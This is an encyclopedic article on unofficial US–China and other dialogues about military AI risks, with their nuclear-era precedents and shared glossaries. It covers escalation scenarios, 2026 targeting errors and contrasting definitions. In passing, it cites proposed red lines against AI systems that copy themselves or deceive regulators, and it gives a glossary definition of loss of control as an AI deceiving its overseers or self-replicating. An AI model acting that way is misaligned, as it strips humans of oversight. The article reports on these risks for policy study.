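# Unofficial Dialogues on Military AI Risks

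## What unofficial dialogues are and which military AI risks they discuss

Unofficial dialogues on military AI are meetings at which academics, retired officers and former officials from rival countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence in warfare. The participants have no government mandate to negotiate, and nothing they sign binds a state. Most known dialogues are between Americans and Chinese. In one of the oldest, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has met since October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants write glossaries, draft rules and recommendations, then try to interest officials at home in them.

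### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 consists of official talks between governments, whose representatives can commit their states. An example is the first US–China government meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and serving officials who attend in a private capacity. Track 2 takes place among non-officials, often former officials, who speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) makes the same distinctions.

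The labels are used loosely. Peter Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that the term "Track Two" "defies easy definition", and that some practitioners prefer this because a firm definition would constrain a process that depends on people. A Princeton University report follows Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who coined the term, in defining it as unofficial interaction that helps leaders by exploring solutions without formal bargaining. Montville also included efforts to shift public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace more safely. The military AI dialogues are aimed mostly at officials rather than the public.

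MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a current example of Track 1.5 dialogue, an August 2026 meeting in Beijing. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, and the American participants included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust. The dialogues on military AI are narrower and mostly Track 2.

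### How a meeting works

The organisation that convenes a meeting invites the participants, sets the agenda and usually writes the summary. US–China talks often have a convenor on each side. Private funders commonly pay for the talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of its talks with Tsinghua, and says the two sides meet in neutral countries. More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). More than 40 attended the next round in Munich in February 2026. Both rounds lasted two days.

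Participants speak as individuals and off the record. Under the usual rule, they may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Most know their government's position well, but nobody expects them to defend it.

Participants spend much of their time defining terms and discussing scenarios. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) records that the US and Chinese teams worked through specific scenarios in Dubai to compare how each would rank AI risks by severity, and were still clarifying what "loss of control" means when they met in Munich. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform". He said the two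 sides misunderstood each other on autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

A dialogue may end in a joint text or in parallel papers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), which runs a similar dialogue on the digital economy, published a "Consensus Agreement" with recommendations both delegations developed for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua have worked more in parallel. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count fourteen rounds of dialogue and three reports on AI terms from each side in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua collection on AI in the two countries. A joint text is better evidence of agreement, though wording that suits everyone tends to be general. Parallel papers show the differences, which can be more useful to an official who wants to know what the other side means by a term.

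Participants in these dialogues also need ways to pass what they discuss to governments. Before a Track 2 round in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former official, told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, but could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same. USIP calls these routes "transfer" mechanisms, which include confidential briefings and memos as well as speeches and op-eds.

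### Why rivals use the format

Deniability is a large part of the appeal of unofficial dialogues. R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over what Track 2 produces. They can take up an idea or drop it. A professor can suggest a limit on a weapon without making an official offer, which a minister cannot do.

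Edelman's other reason is that officials lack the time to spend a hundred hours on one subject or write fifty pages on each part of it, while outsiders have it. USIP's Jennifer Staats adds that experts sometimes talk more openly when no official is in the room, and that a group that meets for years can build trust and keep a second channel open. The governments do not have to like each other for this to work. Edelman described the Brookings–Tsinghua talks as based on mutual interest without mutual trust.

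There are also fewer official alternatives. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. The paper argues that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other AI or nuclear questions, but this is a forecast from a project that has only just started.

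The drawback of deniability is that governments make no commitment to results they can disown. Critics also complain about secrecy, leaks and the doubtful independence of some participants.

### Three dangers on the agenda

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. AI could be used at any of these points. Software that sifts radar and satellite data might report missiles that do not exist. A decision-support system, which sorts information or proposes options for a commander who makes the formal decision, might present a leader with a confident recommendation that there is no time to question. One country's AI might also disrupt the other's command network. A September 2026 Straits Times story, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reports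 a warning from members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The story also cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software can still shape the information those humans see long before they decide.

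Military systems can also fail in conditions nobody tested them in. A machine-learning system infers its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so its makers cannot list in advance what it will do with an unfamiliar input. An image recogniser that finds tanks reliably in a clear desert may miss them in snow, or detect tanks that aren't there. Unfamiliar inputs are common in war, and the enemy creates some of them on purpose. Test and evaluation (T&E) covers the trials and analysis a military uses to establish what a system does and how often it fails. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that T&E for AI differs enough from decades of hardware and software testing to need its own discussion. The stakes are highest for lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action (states disagree on the exact definition). A rival has reason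 to care about these tests because its own ships and aircraft may be nearby when the weapon fails.

AI might also help someone make a biological weapon. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein or gene sequences and can propose new molecules, which could help terrorists as well as drug developers. General chatbots may add to the danger by explaining the science to people without training, and a former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the concern is the use of the two together. The feared user is often a third party rather than the rival state, which makes the subject easier for rivals to discuss. Edelman said that Chinese interlocutors had raised AI-assisted bioterrorism by non-state groups as a real concern.

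### How a malfunction becomes an attack

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and one uses unmanned boats that identify other vessels with AI. One night, heavy spray and an odd radar return lead a boat to classify a rival patrol craft as an incoming threat. It fires a missile, killing three sailors. The boat's owners find the fault within an hour and call to explain. The other government has seen the launch and cannot inspect the code, so it raises the alert level of its forces. Warning software on the first side then flags the alert as preparation for a strike. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens although neither side intended it.

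Participants in the US–China talks have acted out a similar scenario. In an exercise that a former senior US official described to DefenseScoop, one fictional country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot. The players tried to show that an algorithm was at fault, but soon realised that nobody would believe this unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who until then had preferred to discuss broad principles. This is an anonymous American's interpretation of the Chinese reaction.

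A real case followed in the spring of 2026, though the error was in an intelligence report rather than a weapon. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries an agency summary of CNN's reporting, US forces prepared to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because they believed it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the mistake and called off the operation only after military aircraft were in the air. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon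 had issued no statement when the story appeared.

### Military use of AI by late 2026

When the dialogues began, much of this was speculative. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. President Xi has also pressed for faster adoption in China, according to *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026). AI was then used on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System as a data-fusion and decision-support program that helped the Pentagon identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. The system, made by Palantir, draws on more than 150 data sources. US and Israeli forces struck over 1,000 targets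 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

One of the first-day strikes hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count; other counts are higher. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, although the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The site had once belonged to a military compound. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. That record went into Maven, and the school was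 among the recommended first-day targets. Officials blamed the old data, the rush and too much reliance on the software. No public evidence shows that Maven ordered the strike by itself. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, believes that a human decided with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and sees no evidence that its software caused the error, according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. It remains unclear how to divide the blame between the record, the software and the people involved. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

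### The main dialogues

These are the principal unofficial talks on the dangers above:

- The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security.
- The expert talks that produced a draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems.
- The talks on testing military AI, which led to a white paper from INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.
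- The roundtables on AI and nuclear command among experts from the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.
- The workshops on fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that accident, mistake or an unauthorised person could set them off.
- The US–China exchanges that led to two sets of recommendations on AI and biological weapons.

In a separate dialogue, Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers these meetings.

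The similarly named International Dialogues on AI Safety are a separate effort in which scientists discuss advanced AI in general rather than military systems. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites two of their statements. One, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action. The other, from Beijing, proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators.

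## The precedent: unofficial talks on nuclear weapons

Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons began more than sixty years before the first Brookings–Tsinghua meeting on AI, so they have a long record. Some historians credit the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War with helping to bring about a treaty. A US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons ran from 2004 to 2019 and ended without leading to the official talks its American sponsors wanted.

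### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957, when the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for a meeting of scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. The organisers were inspired by a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss security with each other.

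The episode historians cite most concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think these defenses were dangerous. If one country builds them, its rival's cheapest response is to build more warheads, which speeds up the arms race. Defenses also work best against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that has already been hit, so in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first. This reasoning was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military still planned to pre-empt an American attack.

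According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists presented the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defence sites, later cut to one. It remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

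Several pieces of evidence support this account. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation before and after the 1964 talks reported that he had changed his mind. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, recounts that years later a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues and recalled how American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet ones. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for Pugwash's influence in his book *Unarmed Forces*. Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, found among Millionshchikov's papers. The report credits Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, though Millionshchikov had an obvious interest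 in that conclusion.

Alongside the big conferences, a smaller US–Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash contributed, and Kubbig (1996) gives it much of the credit in *Communicators in the Cold War*. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the group's American side from 1962 to 1975.

It is much harder to show that the scientists changed Soviet policy. Rani, a researcher supported by the Forethought Foundation, tested Evangelista's account claim by claim in a 2022 case study. She found strong evidence that the meetings changed the views of Soviet participants, but only weak evidence that those participants changed their leaders' policy. Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. They may also have already concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they had little to lose by giving it up. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's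 view that the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and the scientists' advice was decisive. She also found no evidence that the idea came from Pugwash, since the Americans already had it when they arrived.

Other doubts concern the participants' independence. The Soviet government chose the delegates, watched them and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) examines a 1982 letter in which Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, complained that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries". *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) notes that some Western critics went further and treated scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Yet the delegates' closeness to the state is also the best reason to think that they had influence. Soviet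 leaders respected eminent scientists and listened to them, and a delegate with no standing in Moscow could have spoken more freely but would have had less influence.

Evangelista doubts that the lesson transfers easily to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were rare and therefore special, whereas Chinese and American experts meet often. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have as much access to their leaders as Soviet scientists had. The two superpowers also had roughly equal arsenals by the time they signed, and the Soviet economy was straining under the cost of the arms race.

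### The US–China dialogue of 2004–2019

The American government turned to unofficial talks with China after official contacts had failed. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but the Chinese government was reluctant to go ahead. A programme of exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories ended in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying. In 2002 Bates Gill, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, convened an informal roundtable in Beijing. It went well enough that participants lobbied the American government for a regular process. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that works on weapons of mass destruction, agreed to fund the talks.

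*Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. DTRA spent about $5 million on them over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. CSIS ran the first rounds. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, then took the main role, and the Naval Postgraduate School convened the Hawaii meetings. The Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, affiliated with the foreign ministry.

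This was a Track 1.5 process with more senior participants than most of the AI dialogues. The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants; later ones had more than 80. The Americans included serving officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, along with retired four-star commanders. The Chinese sent diplomats, weapons scientists and military officers. Officers from the PLA's nuclear missile force, now called the Rocket Force, were absent at first, then sat silently against the back wall, and eventually presented papers.

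Much of the early work concerned vocabulary. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that the two sides took four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they were alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side gains from using nuclear weapons first or from racing to build more. The Chinese took the phrase to cover the whole balance of power and wondered whether Washington wanted to freeze China's rise.

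Once they understood each other better, the two sides kept returning to the same dispute. The Chinese feared that American missile defences and precision weapons could together destroy their ability to retaliate. They wanted Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could devastate the other no matter who struck first. Senior Americans conceded during the talks that this was already a fact, but said no president could announce it to Congress, or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection. The Chinese also pressed the United States to copy China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which the Americans regarded as impossible to verify.

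The talks became more revealing as regular participants came to know one another. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level Chinese review of whether to keep the no-first-use pledge. Chinese participants began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans, for instance over whether the pledge would still hold after conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces. Some asked whether the pledge applied to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China.

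One exchange shows how such a meeting can reveal a misjudgment before a crisis. Chinese participants suggested that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would de-escalate it, because the United States depends on them and would have to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could, in some circumstances, warrant a nuclear response. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese participants seemed incredulous, and both sides took the subject more seriously afterwards.

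AI barely featured in these talks. In her chapter of Roberts's collection, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, lists it among the emerging technologies discussed. But Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor, recalls in the same volume that new technologies other than missile defence received little or no attention.

### Why official talks never followed

American officials wanted the dialogue to prepare the way for Track 1 talks. They came close once, when Presidents Bush and Hu agreed on an official nuclear dialogue in 2006. The two defence ministries held a single seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. The Chinese side postponed the follow-up after an American arms sale to Taiwan, and it never took place. The Obama administration issued a new invitation and waited for a response.

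Chinese participants gave several reasons for the refusal. Beijing did not want nuclear weapons to become central to the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. It also expected the Americans to press for details of its forces, which it considered safer to hide because they were smaller. The participants said official talks would come "when the conditions are ripe" but did not explain what the conditions were. Later they added that Track 1 was unnecessary because Track 1.5 worked so well. The success of the unofficial channel thus made it easier for Beijing to treat it as a substitute for official talks.

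The Chinese experts were not the main obstacle to official talks, which several of them openly favoured by the mid-2010s. Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected what appeared to be their unanimous advice. One told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". Washington made few concessions either. It never accepted mutual vulnerability or offered an approach to arms control that addressed Chinese concerns.

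The dialogue then broke down. The Chinese side postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. In 2019, for the first time in several years, no Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii. When the Chinese organisers did not commit to a Beijing round that autumn, the Americans gave them until March 2020 and then formally ended the process. DTRA had lost patience with meetings that produced fewer new insights and drew fewer senior officers, and it wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners. Washington had also warned for years that it would stop supporting Track 1.5 if Track 1 never came, and officials felt they had to carry out the threat. Yao adds that Chinese participants struggled to get visas and that several were harassed at American airports.

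### What the participants thought they had gained

Two reviews of the dialogue appeared at the end of 2020. David Santoro, who had co-organised the dialogue, and Robert Gromoll, a retired State Department official who had attended many rounds, wrote one for the Pacific Forum. The other came from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its director, Brad Roberts, had attended most of the meetings, and in September 2020 he gathered about a dozen experts from each country for a two-day virtual workshop. Participants were therefore evaluating their own dialogue, and DTRA sponsored the Pacific Forum paper. Both reviews still list failures. Santoro and Gromoll call the result a "mixed success", while Roberts judges the process a success that exceeded expectations, though he admits that nobody had set clear objectives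 at the start against which to judge it.

The reviewers put most weight on what each side learned about the other. The Americans learned that China had a developed nuclear doctrine, not just a few foreign ministry slogans, and they reported what they heard to the Departments of State and Defense. Santoro and Gromoll think the Chinese received more information, most of it already public, while the Americans received less but could not have found it elsewhere.

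This knowledge soon became outdated. Chinese participants said repeatedly that their country would not seek parity with the United States and preferred a "lean and effective" force. By 2020 Roberts was asking whether that reasoning still guided Chinese planning. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) gives an estimate of 600 Chinese warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030. That is still short of parity, but it is a different force from the one the Americans had spent years learning to understand. Experts can explain a policy accurately without knowing that their leaders are about to change it.

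The talks also helped the two sides develop shared terms, though they still have no agreed definition of strategic stability. Chinese participants became more receptive to the American definition in the later rounds, just as the Trump administration was dropping the concept. Yao reports firmer progress on China's no-first-use policy. After several rounds, the Americans stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, although they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances.

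The dialogue also trained people, more of them Chinese than American. China's group of specialists grew in numbers and skill, and new institutions joined, while the American group replaced its retirees but did not expand. Newly appointed American officials learned the subject faster by attending, according to Roberts.

Both reviews report a failure of official follow-up. Roberts lists "informed U.S. policy development" among the achievements, but he also writes that American policy did not adapt to the lessons of the meetings. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "informed" means only that officials heard the findings. Lewis Dunn, a former US ambassador who attended many sessions, is harsher in the same volume. He writes that nearly two decades of dialogue did too little to stop the slide towards confrontation, and that the meetings kept repeating old complaints instead of building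 on earlier agreement. Chinese experts at the 2020 workshop thought the Americans had spoiled a useful channel with an unrealistic demand for official talks.

Unofficial contact has continued in other forms, including US–China workshops on fail-safe reviews. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, with a Harvard project, held a Track 2 meeting with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Peach writes that participants suggested missile launch notifications and talks on the responsible use of emerging technologies, and that the American delegation briefed State Department officials after returning.

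### How scholars measure the effects

James Voorhees, a historian of the Dartmouth Conferences, another set of US–Soviet talks, distinguishes direct influence on a state's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably achieved indirect influence and may have achieved direct influence too. Indirect influence is easier to claim because almost any later change in thinking can count as evidence, whereas showing direct influence requires documents, many of which remain classified. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure hamper research.

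Even with open archives, it would be hard to tell whether unofficial talks led to treaties. Governments are more likely to tolerate such talks when relations are already improving, and better relations also make treaties more likely, so a treaty that follows a dialogue may have happened without it. Researchers cannot assign dialogues to rival countries at random, and few formal evaluations exist. Rani mentions one statistical study that found a positive effect on negotiations, but the analyst who reviewed it for the charity adviser Founders Pledge put little weight on the result.

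Rani's answer is to study the most successful case, because if a few large successes account for most of the good that Track 2 does, the method's value depends on whether those successes were real. A commenter on her study, then writing a doctorate on arms control, objected that picking a case for its good outcome reveals little about dialogues in general. Rani accepted that her study cannot show what a typical dialogue achieves. The US–China nuclear talks help fill that gap, since they were long, well funded and well attended but produced no agreement.

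Her method can be applied to any dialogue because it breaks "influence" into questions that a researcher can check separately: whether participants changed their minds, whether they would have done so anyway by reading, whether they reached people with power, and whether those people would have made the same decision without them. Pugwash does well on the first question and less well on each of the others. In the US–China dialogue, Chinese experts came to support official talks and told their government so, but the government declined to hold them.

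Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success to a subject raised at the right moment, lasting networks and a strategy of looking for common interests. Rani attributes it to access to decision-makers, trust built through frequent contact, and a government already inclined towards the proposed policy. The Americans and Chinese built a good deal of trust over fifteen years of meetings and had some access to decision-makers, but neither government was ever inclined to give the other what it was asking for.

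## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The US–China nuclear dialogue held its last meeting in 2019. In October that year, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS started their dialogue on AI and national security. Private donors paid for it, and its first aim was to open a channel of communication.

### How it began

In July 2019 Tsinghua's annual World Peace Forum included a session on AI governance. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and that the two institutions held their first round of talks three months later. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) names Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, as the dialogue's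 founders.

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, said in the webinar that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race by 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had surprised almost everyone. Each government might spend heavily because it believed the other was doing so, and they had very little contact to correct a wrong impression. He also thought the first rules on nuclear weapons had emerged between two superpowers before other countries adopted them, and he expected rules on AI to spread the same way.

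Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation is one of the funders, described a more specific goal to the webinar audience, saying his money was meant to serve the slogan "no harm to citizens". Brookings says that its donors do not determine its authors' views, though its main paper from the dialogue starts from harm to civilians.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, has led the American team in recent years. The team has also included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao said that the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists among them two retired senior colonels, a military lawyer, several professors of international relations and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

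The talks are more official than the Track 2 label suggests. Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. CISS also does research commissioned by Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. As with Pugwash, these ties give participants better access to officials but make it harder to know when participants are speaking for themselves.

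### Surviving the pandemic and poor relations

The two teams moved online during the pandemic and later returned to meeting in third countries. Xiao and Zhu say they kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their lowest. That pace fits the count of nine rounds by February 2024 and fourteen two years later. Meserole thought it helped that the teams had met in person before Covid and got to know one another over dinner.

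The funding source probably helped too. The Pentagon paid for the earlier nuclear dialogue and could end the talks when it lost patience, but neither government could stop the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue by cutting its budget. Beijing could still have stopped its experts from attending.

Meserole described working methods that he thought built trust. The teams published nothing for the first few years. They also exchanged memos before the early meetings, and he found the ones on how AI systems fail to be the most useful. He reasoned that if the Americans believe China does not understand these failures, they will expect it to rush unsafe systems into service and will be tempted to skip safety work themselves to keep up, and that a memo showing China does understand them removes that reason for skipping it.

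The teams also used war games, because they had few real cases of military AI to discuss. Schneider said she began with simple hypotheticals, some of which already involved nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused an accident, which let both teams treat it as a shared problem. In later rounds, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked through an AI error that widened a conventional war. Xiao and Zhu list other scenarios involving autonomous weapons, space and the deep sea, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Each side wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider found the Chinese team's choice of dangers revealing.

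By the spring of 2024, according to Brookings, the teams reported three shared understandings. The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, especially the requirements to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that November. The first two points go little further than the policies both governments had already published.

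Xiao said in 2025 that the talks had met their original goals, but that tension between the governments had made progress difficult and limited. New American sanctions made each round harder. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI that the Chinese could study, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

The agenda has also grown to include the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, which the two sides discussed in February 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues.

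### Why there are two glossaries

The teams set up a working group on terminology to deal with their misunderstandings over vocabulary. It held its first meeting by video in August 2023 (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group*, 2023). The Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the group reached what CISS calls a joint interpretation of 25.

Xiao has said that the teams were encouraged by an earlier glossary, a joint list of nuclear terms that the P5 governments published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Brookings and Tsinghua chose to publish parallel lists instead because, according to Brookings, the teams did not want to weaken definitions until both sides could accept them. Each team drew on its own government's documents where it could. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through the working group, said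 the point was to learn why the two sides define a word differently.

The 25 joint interpretations are not a full set of agreed definitions. Xiao and Zhu say the teams still disagreed about how to separate a weapon's autonomy from its intelligence. The definitions have no official standing, and the American experts state that government policy overrides their definitions.

Brookings published the American list, its *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), on 30 August 2024. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese list in three parts, starting with *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The second part, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), followed the twelfth round in Munich, where each side defined nine terms for AI risks. The third, *Glossary Research on Artificial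 Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers only "loss of control".

These three terms show how far apart the lists can be:

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, need no human during the whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond human prediction. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but always let a human intervene |
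| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have been trained on | Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike, and do not rely only on the machine's judgment |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself | The system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

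If an unmanned boat finds and fires at its own targets but an officer ashore can call it off, the Americans would count it as an autonomous weapon, while the Chinese would call it acceptable because the officer can stop it. The Chinese definition comes from a 2022 government paper, which proposes to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover only weapons that have all five features listed in the paper, including that nobody can switch them off, and few commanders would want one. An American who knows only the Pentagon's definition might mistakenly think that Beijing was offering to give up a whole class of weapons.

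The two definitions of meaningful human control can also give opposite answers. Suppose an officer approves forty targets an hour and sees only the software's recommendation. He has confirmed every strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but lacks the information the American definition requires. Suppose instead that a well-trained crew studies an area carefully and launches a tested weapon that picks out the tanks there by itself. The crew arguably meets the American definition, but nobody confirms each target before the strike.

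Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a concern close to the first case. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, since the person pressing it may have neither the time nor the information to object. The Chinese list includes a broader idea under "controllability", defined as human judgment at every stage, from research to use, with the ability to suspend or terminate a system. Neither side's officials are bound to use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts note that it is not an official military term, and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

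The difference between the two definitions of loss of control matters most for incident reports. A drone that strays off course for a minute before its operator recalls it meets the Chinese definition, because it has not operated as intended, but not the American one, because the operator was in charge throughout. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control to each other, China would have to report far more events.

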